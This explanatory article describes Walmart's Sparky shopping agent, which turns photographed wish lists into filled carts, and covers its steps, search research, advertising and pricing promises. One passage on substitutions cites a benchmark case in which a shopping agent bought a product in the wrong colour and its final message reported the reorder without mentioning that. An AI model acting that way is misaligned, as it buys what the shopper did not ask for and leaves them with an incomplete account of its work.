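# How Walmart's Sparky assistant turns a holiday wish list into a shopping cart

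## What Sparky is and what Walmart announced

Sparky is an AI shopping agent that the American retailer Walmart runs in its app, on its website and in its stores. A shopping agent is software that carries out steps of a purchase for a customer, such as finding products and, in some cases, paying for them. Since October 30, 2026, customers in the United States have been able to give Sparky a list, either as a photo of a handwritten page or as an export from the Notes app, and get back a filled cart. Walmart timed the feature for the holiday season and gave children's Christmas lists as one use.

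### List, cart and order

A list is what the customer wants, in the customer's own words, before anyone has chosen a specific product. "Marshmallows" is an item on a list, and so is "a red bike" in a letter to Santa. A cart holds specific products, with quantities and prices, that nobody has ordered yet. An order is a cart that the customer or an authorized agent has submitted for payment.

Most of the choosing happens between the list and the cart. Someone who writes "paper plates" hasn't specified the brand, pattern, pack size or price, and in a store would decide those at the shelf. With the new feature, Sparky chooses first and the customer sees the result. Walmart's heading for the feature includes the phrase "Ready to Go Shopping Cart", so the feature announced in October stops before payment, which happens when the customer places the order.

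Walmart uses these words more loosely. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026), a report for the trade site PPC Land, quotes a sample exchange that Walmart published with the feature. In its reply, Sparky uses "shopping list" to refer to the result, nine products with prices. So in Walmart's material, a "list" can mean either the note on the refrigerator or the products Sparky picked in response, and only the context shows which.

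### Sparky before the list feature

Walmart launched Sparky in June 2025, at first only in its app. The company's June 6 launch post, *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025), described an assistant built on generative AI. Customers opened it with a smiling "Ask Sparky" button. Sparky covered every product category from the start and could find items, summarize reviews, answer questions about product features and compare products.

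Sparky could also use information from outside the store. In one of Walmart's examples, a customer asks which teams are playing that night and then looks for the right jersey. In another, a customer checks the weather at a beach and gets a suggestion for what to wear. Mohanbir Sawhney's business-school case on Sparky describes the assistant's purpose as replacing keyword search. A customer would state a goal, such as hosting a cookout, and the software would work out which products it required.

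At that stage Sparky recommended products and customers added them to the cart themselves. Walmart wrote that the recommendations would let customers "add to cart with confidence". In the same post, the company said Sparky would eventually accept images, audio and video as well as text, reorder household essentials automatically, and book services. A customer who asked what was for dinner would get a week of meal plans, with the ingredients already in the cart.

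Walmart took a step in that direction the next holiday season, announcing a party-planning function for Sparky on October 31, 2025 (Walmart, 2025). The customer named an occasion, and Sparky returned what Walmart called a "curated list" of things to buy for it, from decorations to champagne and confetti. For a New Year's Eve party, Sparky worked out both what the party needed and which products to suggest. The 2026 feature instead starts with a list that somebody has already written.

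By early 2026, Walmart was telling investors about Sparky as part of its business. *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others* (Modern Retail, 2026) reports the company's February figure for basket size, and *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026) reports the November figure. Walmart has also announced integrations with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

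Sparky could also fill a cart before October 2026. Walmart had introduced it in Mexico by September 24, and according to ejecentral's *¡Es OFICIAL! Walmart integra la IA para hacer la despensa por ti* (2026), the Mexican version could interpret what a shopper needed, suggest alternatives and put products directly in the cart. The October feature let customers give Sparky an existing list instead of describing their shopping in conversation.

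Walmart called Sparky a "shopping assistant" at launch and now calls it a "shopping agent". Press reports use both terms, and sometimes "chatbot", for the same product.

### The announcement of October 30, 2026

Walmart published the news in its online newsroom on October 30, under the title "Sparky Makes Holiday Magic Real". Rijo's report appeared the next day. On November 5, *Walmart’s Sparky AI Shopping Agent Makes Holiday Magic Real* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reprinted part of the post on the food-trade site Perishable News, and *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026) summarized it for Retail Dive.

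The post presented six additions. The one that matters for a holiday wish list lets customers turn a list into a cart. Customers can also show Sparky a picture of a problem to get product recommendations, and make a shelf label flash in a store to find an item. Sparky can write recipes and load the ingredients into the cart, suggest healthier substitutes, and converse in Spanish or French.

Walmart says customers can photograph a handwritten list, or export a digital one from the Notes app, and then "watch Sparky do all the work". That somewhat overstates what Sparky does, since it saves customers the searching by filling the cart, but they still have to check the cart and pay.

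Two of the other additions are easy to confuse with the list feature. One also begins with a photograph, but of an object rather than writing. Rijo describes Walmart's example, in which a customer uploads a picture of a knitted sweater with a hot chocolate stain and asks for help cleaning it. Sparky suggests a color-safe spray before washing, then a gentle detergent, and warns the customer to test the spray on a hidden spot because the red and green yarn might bleed. Product cards follow under the heading "Stain Remover - Sparky's Picks". The customer has not named a product, so Sparky has to infer from the picture what would help. It recommends products, which the customer may or may not put in a cart.

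The recipe feature starts with a dish. Sparky writes the recipe, which determines the ingredients that go in the cart. A customer who photographs a list has already decided roughly what to buy, so Sparky only has to read each line and find a product that fits it. This makes its mistakes easier to spot. A customer who wrote "trash bags" can tell that paper towels in the cart are a mistake, while a customer who asked for party ideas has less to check the answer against.

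Some of the six additions are newer than others. The flashing shelf label comes from "Shop to Light", a tool that Silberstein notes debuted in the Walmart app in October. Walmart has now made it available through Sparky. Walmart had promised image input and recipes that fill a cart at Sparky's launch in June 2025. It also promised automatic reordering and service booking then, but neither is among the six.

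The post is promotional, and Rijo observes that it contains no usage figures and no mention of advertising. It establishes what Walmart offers and from what date, but not how well Sparky reads a seven-year-old's handwriting.

### What counts as a wish list

Sparky takes an ordinary written wish list, on paper or on a phone. Walmart names gift lists, party supply lists and "your children's handwritten Christmas lists". Silberstein gives the example of a child's note to Santa.

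The software's task differs with the kind of list. The person who writes a party supply list usually does the shopping too, so they know what each line meant and can quickly tell whether the cart matches. With a child's Christmas list, a parent photographs it, Sparky picks a product for each line, and the parent then has to judge whether each product is the toy the child had in mind. The child may have written a brand, a character's name or only "a robot". A list of gifts an adult plans to give may be vaguer still, with a person's name and a half-formed idea on each line.

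For customers who have no list to photograph, Sparky suggests gifts based on the recipient's interests, hobbies and age range and the customer's budget. It can also show what a local store has in stock. According to Walmart, Sparky could do this before the October additions.

Walmart had announced an earlier wish list tool on October 31, 2025. Customers used it to save gift ideas for everyone they were buying for, and when they reached a store, they could tap in the app to sort the list by aisle. They still chose the gifts and took them off the shelf themselves. In the 2026 feature, Sparky chooses the products, at least provisionally, and the customer checks its choices.

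Walmart's website also has its own wish lists, which makes the term more ambiguous. A customer's account menu has one entry for Lists and another for Registries, which are saved lists that other people can buy gifts from. Organizations can keep registries too. Blind Cat Rescue, for example, has a Walmart.com page titled "Wish list" at a registry address.

It is not clear whether Sparky can fill a cart from a saved wish list or registry. Walmart's description of the list feature mentions only a photograph of a handwritten list and an export from the Notes app. A customer could perhaps upload a screenshot of a saved list, since Sparky accepts screenshots when the customer wants help with a problem, but Walmart does not suggest using them for lists. This may matter little if a saved list already points to particular products on Walmart's site, because most of the choosing is done and Sparky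 has less to do.

### Where customers can use it

The list feature is available to Walmart's customers in the United States. The post says Sparky is also "scaling to Canada and Mexico" and to American members of Sam's Club, Walmart's chain of membership warehouses. It gives no dates for any of these.

Sparky was already available in Mexico and Canada, though that wording could suggest otherwise. Echeverría (2026), in *Walmart cambia la forma de hacer el super y lanza Sparky*, reported the Mexican launch on September 24. Customers there can search by need, occasion, preference and budget. The Canadian launch came on October 29, one day before the American announcement. That was more than a year after Sparky's debut in the United States, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Walmart Canada launches AI shopping assistant Sparky* (2026). The newer set of features has yet to arrive in either country.

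*Walmart Brings Sparky AI Shopping Assistant to Canada* (Rivett, 2026) reports that Sparky launched there on Walmart.ca and in the mobile app, in English and French. Customers could chat with it to compare products, read summaries of reviews and build a shopping list, such as one for a holiday dinner on a fixed budget. Shopping by image was planned but was not part of the launch, and neither was recipe inspiration. *Walmart launches AI shopping assistant in Canada, but are shoppers buying in?* (Marano, 2026) also lists image shopping as a future plan. At launch, a Canadian parent could therefore ask Sparky for gift ideas but could not show it a child's letter.

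Accounts do not quite agree on whether US shoppers can already talk to Sparky in Spanish and French. Rijo lists this among the features now available to them. Silberstein connects the two languages with Sparky's expansion into Mexico and Canada, and describes them as still rolling out.

Voice also had not launched chainwide when Walmart published the post. Walmart writes in the main text that customers can type, talk or share an image, but adds in a footnote to "talk" that voice is "expected to launch chainwide by the end of the year". Neither the photograph nor the Notes export depends on voice.

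## How a list becomes a filled cart

Walmart published an example with the list feature that gives the clearest view of what happens between the photograph and the cart. In the example, which Rijo quotes, Sparky turns a handwritten holiday list into nine products that cost $64.21 in total. The first product listed is a $16.99 set of 100 Christmas paper plates and napkins. Sparky's reply also contains four short sentences, each of which offers a clue about how the software matched the customer's words to those products.

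### What Walmart's example shows

Sparky begins its reply by describing the list as "matched item by item", so it apparently split the page into separate lines and looked for a product for each one.

Sparky's next sentence is "The Glad trash bags you've bought before are out of stock right now." To write that, Sparky needed the customer's past orders, a way to match a line on the list to one of them, and a stock record. The line may have read only "trash bags", in which case the brand came from the customer's history. The sentence also suggests that Sparky chose a product first and then checked whether the store had it, because a system that started from what was in stock would have had no reason to mention Glad.

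Sparky then names the customer's "usual store", a Supercenter in Rogers, so the stock check covers only that store. Sparky seems to have chosen the store from the customer's habits too. This is convenient for most of the year, but less so for someone spending Christmas in another state.

Sparky's reply ends with "I recommended options for items you haven't purchased before." So for each line of the list, Sparky returns to a product the customer has bought before if one fits, and otherwise recommends one. The reply does not show how many of the nine products Sparky chose each way, or why it recommended the new ones.

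A short line on the list can leave many choices to Sparky. If the customer wrote only "paper plates", Sparky chose everything else about the set and added napkins. The set makes up 26% of the bill, while the other eight products average $5.90 each. Someone who wanted plain white plates for a dinner for six would notice the problem from the product, but probably not from the total.

It is unclear from Sparky's reply whether one of the nine products is a replacement for the trash bags or Sparky left that line empty. It is also unclear whether the products were added to the cart automatically or the customer had to tap to add them.

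### What Walmart has published about the design

Walmart describes Sparky only in outline, as the part that customers deal with in a "super agent framework" and a "multi-agent ecosystem". In such systems, a super agent usually takes the request and passes pieces of it to more specialized programs, such as one that searches the catalog and another that checks stock. Walmart's terms fit that arrangement, but they don't make clear which program does what when a customer sends in a list.

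*Walmart's Sparky*, a teaching case by Sawhney (2026), describes Sparky as working across Walmart's catalog, inventory, pricing, fulfillment and services, and as planning several steps instead of giving single answers. The trash bag sentence is consistent with this, since it combines information from the catalog, order history and inventory.

Broken into steps, the process probably looks like this:

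| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the page | A photo, or text from the Notes app | Plain text | Walmart describes the input; the method is inferred |
| Split the text | Plain text | Separate lines | Walmart's example ("item by item") |
| Interpret a line | One line, plus what Sparky knows about the customer | Product type, brand, size and quantity, as far as the line gives them | Inferred |
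| Find candidates | The interpreted line | A small set of products from the catalog | Inferred from Walmart's ordinary product search |
| Choose one | The candidates and past orders | One product | Walmart's example; the method is partly inferred |
| Check stock | The product and a store | Available or not | Walmart's example |
| Add up | Products, quantities and prices | A total | Walmart's example |

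The real system may not perform these steps separately. A multimodal model, a language model that accepts both images and text, can read a page, split it into lines and interpret them in a single pass. Describing the steps separately is still useful because each can fail in a different way.

### Reading and splitting the page

An export from the Notes app is already text, so it skips the riskiest part of this step, which is converting a photographed list to text. The page may be creased or badly lit, and it may include crossed-out lines, arrows and drawings.

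Good readers of handwriting, whether people or software, use context. After "paper plates" and "napkins", a smudged word is more likely to be "cups" than "caps". But context can also hide a mistake. If the software reads "doll" as "ball", the result is still a toy, and nothing later in the process will flag it. A misreading that produces a nonsense word is less dangerous because the search is more likely to return something obviously odd.

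A list in Spanish or French may add to the trouble, since by Silberstein's account text recognition in those languages is still rolling out.

Splitting a list into items can be difficult because neither the word "and" nor a line break reliably separates one product from another. "Mac and cheese" is one product, while "plates and napkins" is probably two. A long line may wrap onto a second row, and a gift list may have "Grandma" as a heading with three ideas beneath it. Software that misses the heading could search for "Grandma" as a product or fail to record who each gift is for.

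Walmart is not alone in offering this step. Amazon lists "digitizes handwritten lists" among the uses of Rufus, its own shopping assistant.

### Interpreting a line

Once Sparky has a line of text, it has to work out what kind of product the customer wants and which details the line specifies. "Glad 13-gallon trash bags, 2 boxes" specifies nearly everything, while "trash bags" specifies only the product type. Quantities can also be ambiguous, since "2 milk" could mean two cartons or a two-quart carton.

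A common way to fill in the gaps is to have a language model write the search query. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes a shopping assistant, not Walmart's, whose model writes the query using the conversation, the pages the shopper has visited, the contents of the cart and past orders. Sparky's remark about Glad suggests that it uses at least past orders in a similar way.

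Sparky can also invent a meaning for a product name that doesn't exist. Soon after its launch, the host of the podcast Retail Media Breakfast Club asked it about "seven second water", which is not a real product. Sparky gave two explanations, one about drinking water very quickly and another about rinsing the face for seven seconds. Amazon's Rufus, given the same question, replied that the host probably meant eight second water, a hair product. This was an early version of Sparky and may not reflect how the current one behaves. But people write half-remembered product names on lists, and the useful response is to point out the likely mistake.

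Choosing a product type is hard because Walmart has thousands of them. *Campaign-2-PT-RAG* (2026) tested the task on eight Walmart marketing campaigns, such as fresh produce and back-to-school, for which Walmart's experts had marked the right product types. A language model choosing directly from the whole set did poorly on every measure. Searching by similarity of meaning brought in wrong types, such as snack boxes and emergency food for the fresh produce campaign. The paper's proposed method first retrieves likely types and then has the model reason about them. A campaign is broader than most items on a wish list, though an item like "stuff for the school party" is nearly as broad.

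### Finding candidates in the catalog

Walmart's engineers have described in some detail how its ordinary search finds candidate products. Sparky probably uses the same system or a similar one, but this is an inference. The fullest recent account of that search, *Scaling and Stabilizing Large-Scale Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), does not mention Sparky.

The method turns both the query and every product into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. For a product, the software works from the title and from attributes such as type, brand, color, age and gender. It then measures how closely a query vector *q* and a product vector *p* point in the same direction, using their cosine:

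cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

A value near 1 means the model represents the two as close in meaning. A search for "trash bags" can therefore find a product titled "garbage bags". Because the product vectors are computed in advance, the software can quickly retrieve the nearest ones without comparing the query with every product.

During training, the model learns to reduce a combined error:

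*L* = *ω* × *L*(engagement) + (1 − *ω*) × *L*(relevance)

The first part reflects how shoppers interacted with products after a search, and the second reflects whether the product fits the query. Yang and colleagues set *ω* to 0.5, so the two count equally. This makes little difference for a precise line, but when a line is vague, dozens of products fit it equally well, and past shoppers' behavior has more influence on which of them rank highest.

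Much of the paper is about search results that are the right type of product but have the wrong details. In two of its examples, a search for a 32-inch LG television brings up a 65-inch Samsung, and a search for a round Revlon hairbrush brings up a square one by Conair. An older method taught the model mainly from mistakes in product type, such as returning a lamp for a television, and did not teach it enough about these closer mistakes. The engineers added such cases to the training data and moved to a larger model, which they trained on about 900 million query-product pairs drawn from 4 million anonymized searches over a year.

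They tested the new model on an index of 3.6 million products, using 122,000 queries and human ratings, and it placed 4.00% more of the exact matches in the top 20 results than the previous system did. On an index of 200 million products, with 1,000 queries, the share of the top 20 that were exact matches rose 2.01%. In live search, the new model changed the first ten results for 20.85% of traffic. Professional raters compared old and new results side by side, and a standard score that rewards putting the most relevant products first rose 7.34% for the top five. In a live experiment, gross revenue rose 0.50%.

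All of these numbers measure improvements over an earlier Walmart system. They are good evidence that search got better and that brand and size mismatches were a real problem, but they don't show how often a search for "paper plates" still goes wrong.

An earlier Walmart paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Enhancing Walmart E-commerce Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (2025), covers the ordering of results. Walmart used a large language model to train a smaller one that was fast enough for live use. It tested the smaller model for two weeks in August and September 2024 on "tail" traffic, meaning searches that few people make. Visitors added products to their carts at a 1.2% higher rate and needed 1.1% fewer clicks before doing so. Rare searches matter here because people write lists for themselves, in wording that few others would type into a search bar. The gains are small, and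 adding a product to the cart is only a rough sign that it was the right one.

### Choosing one product

When a search page lists the right product fourth, the customer can still find it at a glance. But if Sparky puts the first result in the cart, the cart will contain the wrong product. Scores for the top five or top 20 results therefore make filling a cart from a list look easier than it is.

Sparky can use the customer's own history to choose repeat purchases, but it has to recommend other products. Walmart hasn't explained how it ranks those recommendations or said whether advertisers can pay to be included, but its ordinary search offers a hint. *Long or Short or Both?* (2024) describes a ranking model that combined shoppers' recent and longer-term behavior. In a two-week test on Walmart.com, the model improved key search measures and moved recently popular products up, especially in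 general merchandise (most products other than groceries). If Sparky also favors recently popular products, a vague wish-list item in December will tend to produce whatever other people are buying that month.

Walmart has also published figures on matching products to pictures, in *Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval for E-commerce Visual Search at Scale* (Gupta, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes Walmart's first visual search system in live use, which runs on part of its traffic. A customer supplies a picture of a product and can add a change in words, such as a different color. This is a different task from reading a list, and the paper doesn't connect the system to Sparky, but picture matching becomes relevant if a child has cut a toy out of a catalog and glued it to the wish list.

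The engineers' test set had 3,910 queries about home goods and fashion. They sorted candidate products into four grades:

- an exact match agrees with the query in every respect;
- a near-exact match fully satisfies the shopper's intent, with a minor difference;
- a partial match is the right type of product but may differ in color, style, size or material;
- an irrelevant product is the wrong type, or is meant for another use, age group or gender.

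They then counted how many of the available matches appeared in the top five results. For a picture with no requested change, the system found about 66% of the available exact and near-exact matches for home goods and 67% for fashion. With partial matches included, the figures were 96% and 97%. When the customer asked for a change, the figures for exact and near-exact matches fell to 57% and 59%.

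So the system nearly always finds the right kind of product but is much less reliable at finding the particular one. The exact numbers warrant caution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both the training data and the test results, so the scores partly measure how well Walmart's system learned to agree with Gemini. The test also left out toys.

The grading instructions allow a product from a different brand to count as a near-exact match. That is sensible for a beige sofa, but it can be a problem for gifts, because a nine-year-old who asked for one brand of doll may not consider another brand a close match.

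The system also cannot handle several products in one query. Gupta and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a sofa like one picture and a rug like another. A page covered in cut-out toys would first need to be split into separate pictures, just as a handwritten page needs to be split into lines.

### Checking stock and adding up

Sparky can check stock at a local store, and Ohlemeier cites Walmart's claim that delivery from there can take as little as 30 minutes. If this step fails, it is probably because the store's stock record doesn't match what is on the shelf. A toy may be in another shopper's cart or in the back room, and in December popular toys can sell out after Sparky fills the cart but before the customer pays.

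Walmart has begun recording app use in its stores and tracking shoppers' conversations with staff to learn more about its stores, according to PYMNTS's *The Era of Guessing What's on the Shelf Is Over* (2026). Hari Vasudev, chief technology officer of Walmart's US business, described the effort to the news site The Information. It aims to connect what shoppers want with what is on the shelf.

When a product is missing, the software can offer a substitute, leave the line empty or ask the shopper. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) explains that retailers usually build a substitution system with a model that estimates how much extra demand each similar product receives when the wanted one runs out. If most shoppers who can't get one brand of trash bags take a certain other brand, that brand gets a high weight. A retailer can calculate the weights separately for each store and each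 group of customers. The paper notes that the chosen substitutes often don't satisfy customers, and it describes retailers that text shoppers so they can accept or reject a substitute.

Telling the customer about a substitution matters as much as choosing a good one. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate phone apps, includes a case in which a shopper wanted to reorder a cream-colored Stanley tumbler. The agent noticed that cream might be out of stock and that the page had "Rose Quartz" selected. It tapped "Buy Now" anyway, and its final message reported the reorder without mentioning the color. In another case, an agent skipped mandarin orange chicken because it was unavailable, although the shopper would have accepted grilled chicken strips instead.

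By that standard, Sparky does well in Walmart's example because it reports the missing trash bags in the second sentence of its reply. Walmart chose to publish this one exchange, so it shows what Sparky is meant to do but not how consistently it does it.

Calculating the total is simple arithmetic, and errors in it mostly come from earlier steps. For example, if Sparky reads "1" as "7", the total will include seven boxes of cookies instead of one.

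Small error rates also add up over a list. Suppose each line had a 95% chance of ending in the right product, independently of the others. A nine-line list would then be entirely correct about 63% of the time (0.95⁹). At 99% per line, that would rise to about 91%. These per-line rates are illustrative, and Sparky's actual rate could be higher or lower.

*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) checks whether a shopping agent's final cart has exactly the right products in the right quantities. In one recorded session, the customer wanted seven products, including six copies of a framed cityscape print, and the agent got the whole cart right. But the customer revealed the products in batches of two, two, two and one, so the customer and agent had a chance to sort out each batch before the next. A photographed list gives Sparky everything at once,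 and the customer can't correct mistakes until the end.

### A child's Christmas list

Most of this helps Sparky when the list is for a party. A six-year-old might instead write "a big dinosaur", "Lego" and "a red bike".

"A big dinosaur" gives a subject and a size but no product type, so it could mean a stuffed animal, a plastic figure, a robot or an inflatable costume. Walmart's engineers can train a model to treat a 65-inch television as wrong for someone who asked for 32 inches, but "big" doesn't specify a measurement to compare with a product's size. The child probably has a particular dinosaur in mind, perhaps one that belongs to a friend.

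"Lego" has the opposite problem. It names only a brand, so every Lego set on the site matches it. Search can't narrow the choice, so the result depends on how Sparky ranks products. If it ranks them by popularity, it may well choose a set the child already owns, because children tend to have the popular sets.

"A red bike" doesn't specify a size, which depends on the child's height, even though it seems the most precise of the three. Sparky could match the color and still pick a bike that doesn't fit the child. A toy list that Walmart (2024) published for the holidays two years earlier included bikes with 12-inch wheels and training wheels for $94, which suit a small child, and a mountain bike with 26-inch wheels for $118, which suits a teenager or an adult.

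All three lines lack the child's age, the parent's budget and any record of what the child already has. Six-year-olds rarely write their age on a wish list, and they don't set the budget. Age is among the product attributes in the Walmart search model that Yang and colleagues describe, and the graders in Walmart's visual search test had to reject products for the wrong age group. But Sparky can use the child's age only if it has that information.

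Purchase history is useful for reordering trash bags, but it may be misleading for gifts. A speaker in Walmart's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), a transcript from an investor conference, described putting weekly purchases "on autopilot", such as filling the fridge and replacing laundry detergent, which the speaker called chores. Buying the same thing again works for these chores but is often a mistake for a gift, such as a puzzle the child already received last year.

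The purchase history also belongs to the buyer rather than the child. An aunt with a toddler will have bought plenty of toddler toys, and those purchases could mislead Sparky when she photographs her nine-year-old nephew's list. Grandparents may have no toy purchases in their history, so Sparky would have to treat every item on the list as new, but it would at least avoid that mistake.

Mistakes on this list also cost more. In Walmart's party example, the products other than the plates averaged less than $6, so a wrong one is a small loss. The 2024 toy list had a Wicked doll at $24.97 and a Lego Harry Potter mandrake plant at about $70. Those two and the smaller bike would have filled a list of "a doll", "Lego" and "a bike" for about $189. A different Lego set could raise or lower that total considerably, because Lego sells sets at many prices.

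A parent can fix some vague lines before photographing the list, for example by writing "age 6, under $30" next to "Lego". This helps only if Sparky reads the note as part of the line and respects the price limit. It may not respect the limit. When the host of Retail Media Breakfast Club asked the early version of Sparky for toys between $40 and $50, it showed only toys under $20.

### Whether Sparky asks or picks

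In Walmart's published example, Sparky picks products without asking the customer anything, even for "a big dinosaur", where a shop assistant would ask how old the child is. It then names the store it assumed and notes that it recommended products for the unfamiliar items on the list.

Two early tests give some idea of how Sparky handles vague requests in conversation, though neither involved a photographed list and both took place before the October 2026 additions. In a Bloomberg article carried by Fortune (2025), reporters asked several assistants what to buy their mother for Christmas, and Sparky recommended a pink hooded bathrobe with "Mama Bear" on it. In the other test, on the podcast, Sparky explained what low-toxin coffee was, then asked whether the host preferred beans, ground coffee, instant or capsules.

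A question about coffee is easy to ask and answer because coffee comes in a few standard forms. "Something for mom" has no standard set of options, although a question would help most with that request.

There are ways to make software decide when to ask. The 2025 paper on shopper interest bases its assistant's conduct of the conversation on entropy, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are. If the software gives each candidate product a probability *p* of being the right one, the entropy is

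*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

When one product is certain, *H* is 0. With four equally likely products it is 2 bits, and with 64 it is 6 bits. *H* would be low for "Glad 13-gallon trash bags" and high for "Lego". A designer could have the software pick a product when *H* is below some threshold and ask a question when it is above. Nothing Walmart has published shows whether Sparky uses such a rule.

Asking questions also takes up the customer's time. Walmart promotes the list feature as a way to save time, and a customer who has to answer nine questions about nine lines might as well search for the products. It would be better to ask questions that apply to the whole list, such as who it is for, how old they are and how much to spend on each gift. Sparky already considers age range and budget when a customer asks it for gift ideas in conversation, so it can use the answers.

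Remembering such answers across a whole list is difficult. *RealWorldShop* (2026) tested conversational shopping agents on about 1,200 shopping scenarios with a catalog of 3.28 million products and found that they fell well short of what real shopping requires. Good individual replies did not reliably add up to a successful shopping trip, so the paper proposed having the agent explicitly track what it has learned and plan the session as a whole. With a Christmas list, the agent would need to remember that the child is six when it gets to "red bike", and notice by the end that the dinosaur has used up half the budget.

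## Advertising, prices and personal data in Sparky's choices

When a list says only "paper plates", Sparky picks the brand, which gives Walmart influence over the sale. Walmart also has some influence on an ordinary search page because it decides the order of the results, but there the customer sees several brands and their prices side by side. In a cart that Sparky has filled, one brand gets the sale unless the customer replaces it. This influence is greater when the list is vaguer, so it matters more for gift lists than for groceries.

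A retailer whose assistant chooses products for shoppers could favor brands that advertise with it, charge some customers more than others, or use what it learns about a household for other purposes. Walmart has made detailed public promises about prices, but the role of advertising is much less clear.

### How sponsored prompts work

A sponsored prompt is a suggested question that a brand pays to place inside a conversation with Sparky. Ryan explains in *Will Ads Be Disruptive or Beneficial to Conversational Commerce?* that when a customer taps the prompt, Sparky responds with an answer and an ad the customer can buy from. For example, someone asking about party supplies might see a question about one brand's compostable plates. The ad appears only if the customer taps the question.

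Walmart tested the format from September to early November 2025. PYMNTS's *Walmart Considers Ads in Chatbot* says The Wall Street Journal reported the test on November 25, citing a Walmart sales presentation. Ryan notes that few customers clicked on the test ads, though advertisers were very interested in trying them.

On January 6, 2026, Walmart Connect, the company's advertising business, announced its next steps. Reports differ on whether it was launching ads in Sparky or still testing them. Digiday's *Walmart Connect takes a play out of the Amazon playbook* suggests a launch, reporting that executives said they would put ads in Sparky. PYMNTS's *Walmart Rolls Out Agentic Advertiser Assistant* (2026), which quotes Walmart Connect's own post, reports that the business planned to keep testing ad formats. *Walmart Opens Up Ads in Gen AI Shopping Agent Sparky*, an Adweek article reposted by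 10minhotel, also describes active testing and adds that sponsored prompts may appear when shoppers ask Sparky for product recommendations. The January announcement therefore looks more like a second, more public round of tests than a finished product.

Brands pay for these ads, but none of these reports explains how Walmart sets the price or what label the customer sees. Walmart may price them like its ordinary search ads, called Sponsored Products. Walmart Connect's *Success starts with Sponsored Products* describes an auction that combines a product's relevance with the advertiser's bid. The advertiser pays only when a customer clicks. If sponsored prompts work the same way, a brand would pay for each tap, even if the customer bought nothing.

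Walmart has a strong financial reason to put ads in Sparky. Digiday puts Walmart Connect's 2024 revenue at $4.4 billion, and PYMNTS reports that advertising and membership fees together bring in about a third of Walmart's operating income. PPC Land (2026) reports that sponsored products appeared on 100% of the Walmart searches in one tracking study in the second and third quarters of 2025. A customer who photographs a nine-item list instead of typing nine searches may therefore skip nine pages that would probably have shown ads, and Walmart either loses the chance to show those ads or shows them elsewhere.

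Amazon faces the same choice with Rufus, which began running ads in 2024 and has since added sponsored prompts.

### Whether brands can pay for a place in the cart

A sponsored prompt appears during a conversation, and the customer has to tap it. The list feature turns a photograph into a set of products, so advertising would have to work differently there. For instance, a brand might pay for Sparky to choose its plates when a list includes "paper plates".

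It is unknown whether Walmart sells anything like this. Rijo reported on October 31 that the company had not said whether any of Sparky's picks were paid. In the 2025 sales presentation, advertisers were promised "personalized product recommendations" through Sparky's conversations. That phrase could refer to just the ads behind sponsored prompts or to something broader.

A paid pick is harder for customers to notice than a prompt. In Walmart's stain-removal example, the products appear under the heading "Sparky's Picks", which suggests that Sparky chose them on merit. If a brand had paid for a place under that heading, customers would need a clear label to know it.

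Advertising could also affect the cart even if no one sells places in it. Walmart's ordinary search model learns partly from what earlier shoppers clicked on and bought. If many of them bought a brand of plates because an ad put it at the top of the page, the model could learn to rank that brand higher, unless Walmart's engineers correct for the ad's effect. Sparky might then pick the brand for a customer who never saw the ad. This is a general risk with systems that learn from shoppers' behavior, but there is no direct evidence of it in Sparky.

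Some advertising takes effect before anyone writes a wish list. PPC Land quotes Karsten Weide's prediction that brand advertising will become more important as companies try "to influence consumers before they tell their agent what to do". Toy companies have long done this with children. A child who writes "Lego" instead of "building blocks" has chosen the brand, and if Sparky follows the list, it need not search for competing products.

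### Experiments on how AI agents choose products

Researchers have tested what influences AI agents' shopping choices, though not with Sparky. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store and had agents based on several leading AI models choose products in it. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, its price, its reviews, and whether it had a "sponsored" tag or an endorsement from the store, so they could measure the effect of each feature separately.

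All the models favored products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. Sponsored tags made the agents less likely to choose a product, while endorsements made them more likely to. The researchers also had a seller's AI agent make small changes to product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, and found that this could substantially increase a product's share of sales.

Order also mattered in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which Bansal, Hua and colleagues had agents acting for customers deal with agents acting for competing businesses. The customers' agents tended to take the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

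These results apply only partly to Sparky. The agents in both experiments acted for a customer in a market that somebody else ran. In the mock store, they could see which products were sponsored and count that against them. Walmart runs both the store and the agent, so it decides whether the model that picks products is told which ones are sponsored. Without that information, the model can't count sponsorship against a product.

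The preference for products near the top is more likely to carry over to Sparky. If Sparky takes ranked candidates from Walmart's search and has a language model choose among them, the ranking could influence the choice even when several products fit equally well. Paid placements in that ranking would then help advertisers even if the model had no instruction to favor them. A simple safeguard would be to remove ads and shuffle the remaining candidates before the model chooses, but it is unknown whether Walmart does either.

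The result on descriptions probably applies to Sparky too, because it depends on what sellers do. Companies that sell through Walmart's site have a reason to write product pages that Sparky is more likely to choose, for example by including phrases that people put on holiday lists. Some of this would help customers, since a clear description makes a good match easier. But a seller could also describe an ordinary set of plates as "perfect for every Christmas party" just so that Sparky picks it for vague items on a list.

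All of this work dates from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The models in the mock store also differed from one another, so nobody can work out Sparky's biases from another agent's.

### Walmart's promise about prices

John Furner, Walmart's chief executive, made a promise about prices in a letter to customers on September 25, 2026. "We price the product, not the person," Furner wrote. Dina (2026), in *Walmart rules out personalised pricing, including by its AI assistant*, sets out three commitments from the letter:

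- Walmart will not set prices according to who a customer is or the time of day.
- Its shopping tools, including Sparky, will not use what customers share to raise prices, and will not hide cheaper options that meet their needs.
- Customers will decide whether to share extra details in return for more personal help.

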